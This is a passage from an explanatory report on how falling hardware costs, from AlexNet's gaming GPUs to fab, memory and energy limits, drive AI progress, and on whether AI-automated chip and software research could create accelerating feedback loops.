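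If a dollar buys 30% more computation, a laboratory can run 30% more experiments on the same budget or make each one larger. Larger experiments may matter more than additional small ones. The transformer's advantage was much smaller at small scale, so a researcher who could afford only small tests might have underrated it. Some methods may even look worse than existing ones until someone tries them at scale.

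Nobody has a good measurement of how much algorithmic progress comes from additional computation for experiments, but it is possible to set an upper limit. Suppose all of it did, and none came from better ideas or more researchers. The length of training runs doesn't matter here, so cheaper hardware would account for about 30% of algorithmic progress, the share in the figures from Pilz and colleagues. Its share of total progress would then be about 23%. If experiments made no difference, that share would stay at 12%. The true share is probably closer to 12%, since ideas, researchers and engineering all contribute, but this is a guess.

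### Gaming GPUs in 2012

The share of growth that came from cheaper chips is a poor guide to whether a particular advance could have happened without them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run of GPT-4 cost about $40 million. If price-performance improves by 33% to 41% a year, the same computation would have cost $700 million to $1.2 billion on chips from ten years earlier, and OpenAI might never have raised that much for a single run.

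The clearest case is from 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet image-recognition contest. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for about 15% of the test images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The result persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks.

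AlexNet took five to six days to train on two Nvidia GTX 580s, video game graphics cards that launched at about $500 each. At peak speed, the two cards could do about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in six days. A single H100 training at 40% of its peak speed can do that many in a little over an hour.

The university group used a type of network that dated from the 1980s, and video game players had already paid for the development of the graphics cards it ran on. The cards provided enough computation at a price the group could pay without asking anyone's permission. If the same computation had cost ten times as much, the hardware would have cost about $10,000, which a laboratory could still afford but would have found harder to justify for a method that most of the field had dismissed. At 33% a year, price-performance takes about eight years to improve tenfold, so a group that decided to wait for the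 price to fall could have waited until around 2020.

Cheap hardware probably mattered most in the early years of deep learning because budgets were small. Epoch AI suggests that the first deep-learning researchers scaled up quickly on small GPU clusters, and that growth slowed once training runs exceeded about 10²² FLOP and required large dedicated clusters, though it isn't confident in this explanation. Once companies were willing to spend billions, they could offset higher chip prices by spending more.

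Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hardware price-performance would have improved 7- to 11-fold over those seven years, so the cost of an equally accurate network fell by a factor of roughly 300 to 500. Hardware contributed between a third and two-fifths of this reduction. Its share is higher here than at the frontier because the accuracy target is fixed, so growth in spending is not part of the calculation.

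### The price of an answer

Hardware also plays a fairly small part in the falling price of inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of running a model through a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

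| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× cheaper a year | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7× | too few models | too few models |

The programming figure has a 90% interval from 0.7 to 32, so it is consistent with no fall. Open-weight models are useful here because competition should keep their prices close to cost. On the mathematics test, prices for all models fell 2.5 times as fast as prices for open ones. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to competition cutting profit margins.

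One estimate is based on the assumption that chips of a given speed get 30% cheaper each year, so a dollar buys 1.43 times as much computing power as the year before. On that assumption, hardware accounts for about 23% of the fall in the price of open models, and better algorithms and software account for the rest. Hardware's share may be smaller, because generating answers depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and bandwidth per dollar grew by only 8% to 26% a year. At that rate, hardware's share would be 5% to 15%.

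The estimate also depends on which models are included. When the sample includes every open-weight model, the price of achieving a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers optimise for speed or for abilities that these tests don't measure.

A 2025 Epoch AI study, which *The Price of Progress* also cites, found that prices fell much faster, between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. It compared prices per token, but newer reasoning models use many more tokens to answer a question, so an answer can cost more even when each token is cheaper. The Epoch study also started in 2023 or earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and covered far fewer models. Both studies found that prices fell fastest for the highest scores. In *The Price of Progress*, the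 price of the best GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Hardware's 1.43-fold yearly contribution would account for 16% of a 10-fold fall and 5% of a 1,000-fold fall.

Software alone can cut prices quickly. The Decoder reports Nvidia's claim that it raised the output of one large model, DeepSeek-R1, 2.7-fold in six months on the same hardware. Nvidia has an obvious interest in reporting a large gain, but even half that gain would exceed a year of hardware progress. A broader estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from November 2026, is that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the rated speed of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated speed therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

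Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing by a factor of about 10 a year, while the number of tokens the world could produce with a model of fixed size is growing by a factor of 3.4. It calls the demand figure highly uncertain, partly because nobody knows the average size of the models people use. If that figure is even roughly right, it helps explain why chip rental prices rose in 2026.

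The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen, but the cost of running the top-scoring model through these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold per year, as developers built larger models that reason for longer. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes 100 times as many tokens, that answer costs 10 times as much.

Some recent progress came from paying more per answer. On GPQA, holding the cost of the test constant removes about half of the improvement over time. The effect is much smaller on the mathematics and programming tests, where the best models improved only 12% to 14% faster than models at a constant cost. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that these skills benefited more from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct answers and doesn't directly make each answer more expensive.

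## How much further can the cost of computation fall?

Physical limits probably won't stop computation getting cheaper this decade, because the energy used per operation could still fall by a factor of 100 or more before reaching them. Expensive factories, memory prices and the cost of everything around the chip are likely to matter sooner. Price-performance will probably grow by between 10% and 45% a year to the end of 2030, compared with 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

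### How small can transistors get?

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores, the units that calculate in parallel, explain nearly all of the growth in 32-bit speed. The paper then extends both trends until each reaches a limit. In this projection, transistors stop shrinking between 0.7 nm, about the size of a silicon atom, and 3 nm. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until the cores are about as simple as those in the simplest past designs. The median dates for the two limits are 2030 and 2033, and the fastest GPUs level off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

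Nvidia has almost reached the bottom of that range. Each GPU in a GB200 system can do 90 trillion 32-bit operations a second, although it needs two dies. But the model covers only 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out tensor cores and stacked dies, so reaching its ceiling would not end progress in AI chips.

The model also uses the name of the process node to represent transistor size, but these names no longer match any real dimension. At the 3 nm node, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nm apart, and the 2022 industry roadmap projects that this distance will shrink only to 38 nm by 2037. If transistors shrank that much in both directions, a die could hold just 1.6 times as many. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, a 2021 essay by Veedrac, argues, however, that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works. The roadmap is probably the better guide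 to costs before 2030, because it covers what manufacturers expect to build.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also estimate that a dollar would buy 10²² to 10²³ FLOP at the limit, which looks like a mistake. A $1,000 GPU running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years would do about 10²² operations, or 10¹⁹ per dollar. In replies to readers of *Predicting GPU performance* on the forum LessWrong, they said they had wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found prices too hard to predict.

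### The energy of an operation

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient chips could get if designers kept to CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all modern processors. They add up two costs:

> energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

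The first term is the energy needed to switch transistors. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, a few thousandths of an attojoule (10⁻¹⁸ joules) at room temperature. Reliable switching needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. A 4-bit multiplication takes at least 30 switches, and as many as 3,000 with control circuits included.

The second term, for charging the wires that connect the transistors, probably dominates. The capacitance of a wire, which determines how much charge it takes to change its voltage, has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Cutting the voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would reduce the energy 36-fold, but circuits become slow and unreliable at very low voltages.

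Ho and his co-authors drew values at random from a plausible range for each quantity and repeated the calculation many times. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Since they assume that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what an H100 achieves. The uncertainty is large, and they put the remaining room for improvement at a factor of 50 to 1,000.

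Chips have come only slightly closer to the limit since then. The B300 does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second at 1,100 watts, or 2 × 10¹² per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100. Efficiency has therefore improved by 13% a year over three years, and it could still improve by a factor of about 140. Del Sozzo and colleagues find much faster growth in efficiency since 2007, but their trend includes the switch to tensor cores and 16-bit numbers. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, the rate that Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic, chips would reach the limit in about 19 years.

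Moving data could become a problem much earlier. The estimate covers only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. Reading from external memory takes about 5 picojoules per bit, so fetching one 4-bit number uses over 90,000 times as much energy as an operation would at the limit. A chip can spread that energy over many operations by using each number many times, as it does in training.

Chips also achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when they have to communicate with each other. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled three-month training runs and found that this share begins to fall significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond 10³¹ FLOP, a run cannot be completed in three months even at low efficiency. Processing more data between updates, or making models wider with fewer layers, could raise both limits. Without such changes,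 an operation could cost more in a very large run than in a smaller one.

### What if chips were free?

The hourly cost of running an H100, before any profit, came to about $2.21 in the earlier estimate. Of this, $0.74 was for the chip, and about $0.20 of the cost of capital was for the money tied up in it. If Nvidia gave the chips away, the owner would still pay:

> cost per FLOP = ($0 for the chip + $0.11 for electricity + $1.16 for everything else) ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved)

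If chips were free, the 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $89 million instead of $155 million. That would save only 43%, because servers, networks, buildings and upkeep together cost more than the processors.

This floor can fall, because much of a data centre's cost depends on how much power it supplies. A chip that does more operations per watt therefore lowers both the electricity cost and the building cost of each operation. Suppose price-performance keeps growing at 49% a year for five years, but operations per watt grow at only 13% a year and other costs per operation fall at that same rate. A dollar spent on hardware would buy 7.3 times as much speed, but the full cost of an operation would fall only 2.7-fold, or by a factor of 1.22 a year. This helps explain Bajarin's finding that buyers of AI hardware now look at the whole installation's output per watt and per dollar.

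Electricity alone sets a much lower floor. Ho and colleagues calculate that powering an H100 for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price. At that rate, the chips in the 10²⁶ FLOP run use about $5 million of electricity. At the estimated CMOS limit, the same run would use about $24,000 worth. For now, getting a site with enough power may be harder than paying for the electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), building a gigawatt data centre takes about two years.

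### More expensive factories

Each new node needs more expensive machines and more steps per wafer, which is why the cost per transistor stopped falling. Bajarin expects chip makers to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on wafer-making equipment in 2026, mainly because each wafer needs more processing, and only partly because companies are building more factories.

Estimates of the cost of the newest factories vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* estimates that a 2 nm plant making 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. Bajarin's model gives $28 billion to $30 billion for 50,000 wafers a month. Recovering $30 billion from the smaller plant over five years at full capacity would add $25,000 to the cost of each wafer, which is most of the reported 2 nm price of about $30,000. Bajarin's estimate therefore fits current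 prices better, though a plant can earn money for much longer than five years.

### Printing finer lines for less

High-numerical-aperture (high-NA) lithography machines use the same extreme-ultraviolet light as standard machines but collect it over a wider angle, which lets them print finer lines. One exposure can replace two or more on a standard machine. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* prices ASML's high-NA machine at about $380 million and its standard one at $235 million. If both worked at the same speed, the high-NA machine would be worth buying wherever it replaced two exposures.

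AI chips benefit less from high-NA lithography than phone chips do. A high-NA machine prints only half the usual area per exposure, so a die as large as the B200's needs two precisely aligned exposures. TSMC plans to adopt the technology only in 2030, two years after its A14 node is due to enter volume production, which suggests it doesn't expect high-NA to cut costs before then.

Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, claims it can do far better with X-rays from a particle accelerator, which have a shorter wavelength and can print fine lines in a single exposure. According to TrendForce (2025), its chief executive, James Proud, says it could cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer by 2030 to about $10,000, from the roughly $100,000 that Substrate itself forecasts. Compared with the roughly $30,000 that press reports give for a 2 nm wafer in 2026, the saving would be about two-thirds. SemiAnalysis'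 *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* lists a more modest company claim of 50% below existing options.

Substrate has shown test patterns with contacts 12 nm across and connections 30 nm apart, which it says it printed with a prototype (Bits&Chips, *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC*). A factory would also have to print dozens of aligned layers on thousands of wafers a day and get working chips from them. *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (Hutcheson, 2025) noted that the company had nothing for sale and that its method resembles one IBM demonstrated in the early 1990s. Some experts told Hutcheson that Substrate "definitely" has something, but Fox Chapel Research likened the venture to a fraud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized*. *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator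 X-ray lithography* (Li, 2026) reported in August that a second company, Inversion Semiconductor, is pursuing accelerator-based X-ray lithography.

Even much cheaper wafers would save AI buyers little. If a chip like the B200 used 2 nm wafers, cutting the cost of each wafer from $30,000 to $10,000 would save about $1,000 per chip, or 3% of a $32,000 price.

### Stacking, packaging and memory

Designers can also stack dies. This shortens the wires between them and lets designers make the parts that no longer shrink, such as SRAM, on an older, cheaper node. Stacking doesn't make the transistors cheaper, and heat from the lower dies has to escape through the upper ones.

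Failures also compound across the layers of a memory stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of working after assembly, a stack of 12 works 89% of the time and a stack of 16 works 85%. Bajarin gives this as a reason that stacks can have a poor yield even when the individual memory dies test well.

Stacked memory and advanced packaging are already in mass production, so further savings depend on improving existing processes. If 95% of B200 packages worked, rather than about 79%, each chip would cost about $800 less.

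New memory factories could cut costs more than any of these changes. In the last bust, DRAM prices fell by perhaps 70% or more from their peak. The same fall from the $4 per gigabit expected for HBM4 would cut the cost of 192 gigabytes from about $6,140 to $1,840. This would require no new physics, but it probably won't happen soon, because Bajarin reports that buyers have already claimed nearly all HBM supply into 2028.

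### Chips for inference

A general-purpose GPU uses many of its transistors for flexibility. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can do per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them are used for the operation itself, that third is about ten times what a bare multiplier needs. A chip designed for one kind of inference could leave out some of the excess transistors or use the space for memory, since the speed of writing answers often depends on how fast the chip can read data. The risk is that developers change their models and the chip no longer suits them.

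Specialised chips already ship in large volumes. Epoch AI reports that shipments of TPU computing power from Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. However, TPUs are also used for training, so these figures don't measure how much a chip gains by giving up the ability to train.

According to Future Timeline (2026), Nvidia claims that GPUs that do both produce up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and lower the cost per token by a factor of up to 35. The B300's peak 4-bit speed per watt is only about 4.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed per watt. The remaining factor of about 11 must come from software, from linking more chips within a rack, and from choosing workloads that show these improvements at their best, so most buyers should expect much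 smaller gains.

### Terafab and other new plants

In March 2026 Elon Musk announced that his companies would build their own chip factory, Terafab (Carlson and Grush, 2026, *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*). The plan is to make, package and test chips on one site. Most of any saving from owning the factory would come from not paying the profit margins of the foundry and the chip designer.

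The project has money and a site but no finished factory. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports a partnership with Intel and filings for an investment of $55 billion, which could grow to $119 billion. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) cites industry data that list the $16.8 billion first phase among October's construction starts. But in early December, county officials were still reviewing permits and called the process a step towards breaking ground, according to KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*. Construction is due to run until the end of 2028. Peddie writes in *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab* that a smaller research factory near Austin is supposed to make the first batches of a Tesla chip in late 2026 or early 2027.

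Musk's stated goal is to produce enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, according to Engadget's *Intel gets on board with Musk's Terafab project* (2026). If those chips were like the B300, which uses 1,100 watts and has two large dies, Terafab would need to produce about 3.9 million wafers a month. At Bajarin's cost for new capacity, the first phase would pay for about 29,000 wafers a month, and the full $119 billion would pay for about 205,000. Even if all the money went to wafer production, Terafab would fall short of the goal by a factor of nearly 20.

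New operators also tend to start with poor yields. Musk intends the chips for his own cars, robots and space data centres, so other AI developers would benefit mainly if his companies stopped competing with them for TSMC's capacity. TSMC is likely to add more supply before 2030. It has nearly 20 factories in progress and expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027, although its proposed Texas plant would not open until 2031.

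### The range to 2030

Dally predicts another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency but doesn't say when. If the whole gain arrives over ten years and chip prices stay the same, price-performance will grow by 26% a year. This is close to two historical rates. In the data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, speed per dollar grew by about 24% a year, excluding the one-off gain from switching to tensor cores and 16-bit numbers. *Trends in GPU price performance* found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.95 years for the best GPUs at any given time, which is also 26% a year.

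| Case | Assumptions | Growth per year | Gain from end of 2025 to end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tenfold gain takes 20 years; HBM stays at $4 per gigabit | 10% | 1.6× |
| Middle | Tenfold gain takes 10 years; prices unchanged | 26% | 3.2× |
| High | Tenfold gain takes 10 years; Nvidia's margin falls from 80% to 60% | 45% | 6.3× |

The low case assumes that Nvidia adds only the extra cost of memory to its prices. If it kept its 80% margin on that cost too, growth would be 3% a year. In the high case, competition from Google's TPUs and other custom chips cuts Nvidia's margin from 80% to 60%. This halves the price of a chip, which equals about three years of progress at the middle rate.

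Growth could exceed 45% if developers learned to train and run models using numbers with even fewer bits, or if memory prices collapsed as well. Growth is unlikely to be steady in any of these cases. Because high-bandwidth memory is largely sold out into 2028 and most new factories are unfinished, buyers may see little improvement for the first two or three years and most of the gain near the end of the decade.

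## Could AI itself make chips cheaper?

AI could make chips cheaper by doing some of the research and engineering needed to improve them. Google already uses AI to help design its own processors, but automating design work would save most buyers only a few percent. Costs would fall much further only if AI did most of the research behind chips, and buyers would still have to wait years for new factories.

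### The research behind Moore's law

For half a century, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but only because the industry kept adding researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

An earlier version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), explains the method. The economists added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the research was on semiconductors. They then divided total spending by the average income of American men with university degrees to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Their main measure rose 18-fold, and other ways of counting the industry's research gave increases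 of 8-fold to 26-fold.

They relate the two trends with a simple equation:

> growth in density = research productivity × number of researchers

Growth stayed about constant while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity must have fallen by the same factor. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each one took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before.

If AI doubled the research effort overnight and the effort then stayed constant, the next doubling of density would take one year instead of two, and each one after that would take 14% longer than the last. Five doublings would take just under seven years instead of ten, and progress would then be back to about its old pace. To speed up progress permanently, AI would have to keep adding research effort.

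Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this a decline in productivity. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add far more transistors than the first did. That is a fair objection to the word "harder", but an AI developer still benefits from getting twice as much computation for the same money, however many transistors that takes.

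Two other problems matter more. First, research spending pays for laboratories, equipment and test wafers as well as people, so AI that supplies only ideas and software would replace just part of it. Second, chips kept getting denser after the cost per transistor stopped falling, so more research of the same kind might have produced even denser chips without making transistors cheaper.

### What AI has done in chip design

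AlphaChip, a Google system, uses reinforcement learning to arrange the parts of a chip on the silicon, trying many layouts and getting a score for each. Google introduced the method in 2020 and later published it in *Nature*, claiming that its layouts were better than those of human designers.

A paper presented in 2023 at ISPD, a conference on the physical design of chips, questioned those performance claims. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the critics hadn't run the method as *Nature* described it. The critics didn't first train it on other chips, so it had no earlier experience to draw on. They also ran a twentieth as many of the processes that try out layouts, used half as many GPUs, and stopped training before the results had settled. Goldie and colleagues added that the test chips were unlike modern ones and the conference paper had not been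 peer reviewed.

If these complaints are right, the 2023 test underestimated AlphaChip. But Goldie and colleagues helped develop the method, and a tool that needs far more computing power to beat its rivals also costs more to use. Goldie and colleagues report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used AlphaChip in its most advanced chips and that outside chipmakers have extended it. This is good evidence that engineers find it useful, but not of how much cheaper the chips became.

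AlphaEvolve, also from Google, improves code. An engineer supplies a starting program and an evaluator, software that scores each new version. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), language models then propose changes, the evaluator tests them, and the best correct programs become starting points for the next round. Chip designers also describe circuits in code, so the same method can simplify a circuit. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists circuit simplification for AI chips among AlphaEvolve's applications, along with data-centre scheduling and more efficient training of language models.

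The method works only where software can reliably evaluate the result. A computer can check whether a simpler circuit still gives the right answers, but engineers eventually have to test a new etching process on real wafers. AI should therefore help with chip design sooner than with manufacturing.

*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) predicts much larger gains from automated design. It argues that AI could evaluate thousands of possible processors in weeks, while a human team would need months or years. Designers could then fit a chip to the models people are using now instead of guessing what they will use in two or three years. This would make specialised inference chips less risky, because developers would have less time to change their models before the chip arrived. The argument is based on an analogy with other fields where AI has succeeded, which is weaker evidence than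 a working chip would be.

### What better design could save

Earlier cost figures put rough limits on the savings. If a better layout made each B200 die 5% smaller, the two dies would cost about $60 less, or 0.2% of the chip's price. If AI halved the $10 billion that Nvidia spends on a generation of GPUs, the saving would be about $1,000 per Blackwell chip, or 3%.

Cheaper design could matter more by letting smaller companies design their own chips and avoid Nvidia's margin. The custom chip in the earlier example cost $5 billion to develop and broke even after about 333,000 units. If AI cut the development cost by 94%, to $300 million, the chip would break even after 20,000 units. The new designers would still have to find wafers, memory and packaging.

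AI could also find designs that do more work with the same silicon. Dally's predicted tenfold gain in hardware efficiency depends on such ideas, and faster design might bring it sooner. AI would have a large effect on price-performance by finding such designs repeatedly.

### Three feedback loops

Cheaper computation lets developers train better AI, and better AI could do more of the research that makes computation cheaper. A set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, gives the steps:

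> better AI → more tasks automated → faster hardware progress → cheaper computation → better AI

The slides summarise a framework that Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published in 2023. In his model, training AI with more computation or better algorithms lets it do a larger share of human mental work, with each task weighted by how much people earned doing it in 2020. As AI takes over tasks in hardware research, the research effort grows. Doubling the effort in a given year less than doubles the useful research, partly because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Hardware improves as the total useful research accumulated over the years grows.

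Cheaper chips also lower the cost of running AI systems that do research. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that it would cost about $10 an hour to rent as much computing speed as a human brain may have. If AI could do a researcher's work at that price, halving the cost of computation would double the number of AI researchers a company could run on the same budget.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three loops. It gives the odds that each one, by itself, would keep AI progress accelerating once AI research is automated:

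| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before developers benefit | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms | Developers update or retrain their models | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | Manufacturers test and produce the new chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips made | Builders finish new factories and equip them | about 80% |

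Forethought gives only qualitative reasons for these odds, so they are best read as judgements. The loops it considers most likely to work are also the slowest. In chip production, a second factory can make about as many chips as the first without any new ideas, if equipment, materials and power are available. But the factory takes years to build, while a developer can use a better algorithm in the next training run.

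### When does a loop accelerate?

A loop through research accelerates only if each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency. For chips, efficiency here means computation per dollar:

> efficiency = constant × (cumulative research)^r

The exponent r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed budget. If chips become twice as efficient, AI can do twice as much research each year. But doubling the cumulative total again takes twice as much new research as the last time, so:

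> time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1 − r)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time and progress stays exponential. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If r is 0.5, each takes 41% longer, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

Moore's law was well above this threshold. Research effort grew at 6.8% a year and density at about 35%, both as continuous rates, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of research. Computation per dollar has grown more slowly, by about 26% a year over the long run, which would imply an r of about 3.4 if research effort still grew at its old rate. Effort may have grown much faster during the AI boom, but it would have to grow by more than 26% a year to bring r below 1. For the cost of a transistor at the newest nodes, though, r is around zero or negative, because costs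 have stayed flat or risen despite the research.

Delays change the result a lot. Suppose r is 2, computation per dollar is growing by 26% a year, and AI takes over all chip research on a fixed budget in year 0. In the first case, the AI can use better chips as soon as it invents them. In the second, it has to wait three years for a factory to be built, so its chips are always based on what it knew three years earlier.

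| Years after AI takes over | Annual growth, no delay | Annual growth, three-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 42% | 26% |
| 6 | 112% | 36% |
| 9 | No limit, since about year 8.7 | 50% |
| 12 | | 77% |

With the delay, nothing changes for the first three years, because all the new chips come from earlier research. Growth then rises steadily. By year 12 a dollar buys about 55 times as much computation as in year 0, which is still far slower than an explosion. Physical limits would matter soon afterwards, since the energy used per operation can fall only about 140-fold with the present type of circuit.

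The example assumes that twice as much computation produces twice as much research. This assumption overstates AI's effect, because AI can speed up only some of the work.

### Experiments, construction and suppliers

To develop a manufacturing process, chip makers have to print test wafers, measure them and find out why dies fail. Suppose these physical steps take up a quarter of the development time. If AI did everything else ten times as fast, development would be about three times as fast. Even if AI did everything else instantly, development would be only four times as fast.

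Davidson's growth model has a similar limit for the whole economy. With technology and physical capital held constant, an unlimited supply of mental work raises output only about fourfold. More capital or better technology would raise the limit, just as better simulations could replace some test wafers. AI could also choose experiments more carefully, so that researchers learn more from each wafer. Manufacturers would still need to test a process on real wafers before mass production.

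Construction is harder to speed up. Even Terafab, which already has money and a site, isn't due to be finished until the end of 2028. Money is probably not the main obstacle. A plant that makes 50,000 of the newest wafers a month at $30,000 each takes in $18 billion a year and costs about $29 billion to build, so owners already have a strong reason to build quickly. Better planning by AI can't make concrete set much faster or deliver a machine that hasn't been built yet.

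Many of those machines come from very few companies, and lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory will probably stay scarce into 2028. A chip that AI designed in a week would still wait as long to be made as any other. Suppliers with few competitors, such as Nvidia, can also keep much of any saving as profit.

AI can also raise chip prices by increasing demand. Davidson warned in 2023 that if AI added trillions of dollars to the economy, heavy demand for chips could raise their prices again. Memory prices rose several-fold in 2026, long before AI had such a large economic effect. So far, AI has probably raised chip prices more through demand than it has lowered them through better design.

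These objections are strongest for the next five years or so. Over twenty years, companies could build many more factories and train new suppliers, and a three-year delay would matter much less than whether r is above 1.

### Are the present loops strong enough?

For software, the best available estimate is that AI doesn't yet improve itself fast enough to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would speed up even if the amounts of human labour and computation stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three effects:

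> return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to AI research have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. They set the last term at 6.5, so a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. With these values, the loop sustains itself if a one-point gain in the index increases research effort by at least 15%.

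The current figure is around 9%. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, up from roughly no measurable benefit at the start of that period. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

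Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that research output tends to rise by less than AI speeds up people's own tasks, because human labour accounts for only a fraction of research. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, surveyed technical workers more broadly, and they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

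But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. One estimate cited in the paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%. The loop would then sustain itself if Anthropic's engineers were right about their productivity, but would fall short if the true gain were twofold. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of AI on research also seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

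The calibration covers only algorithms, but the same formula gives a rough threshold for chips. If the return to chip research is between 2 and 5, and cheaper computation improves AI as much as better algorithms do, the threshold is a 3% to 8% increase in chip research effort for each one-point gain in the index. That is easier to reach than the threshold for software. However, Anthropic's engineers write software, so their experience is weak evidence of how much AI helps someone developing a 2 nm process. The formula also leaves out the years between a discovery and a working factory.

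Software and hardware loops could strengthen each other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years, although that is only enough time to build two successive generations of factories. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent infinite growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The same economists write in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that explosive growth depends on whether AI's self-improvement outweighs the diminishing returns to research.

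Past prices might give little warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that AI development can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. It suggests measuring the feedback loop directly, including how long each development cycle takes. For chips, that means measuring how much AI shortens design, testing and construction, because computation per dollar may not change until the next factories open.

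## What do forecasts of advanced AI assume about the price of computation?

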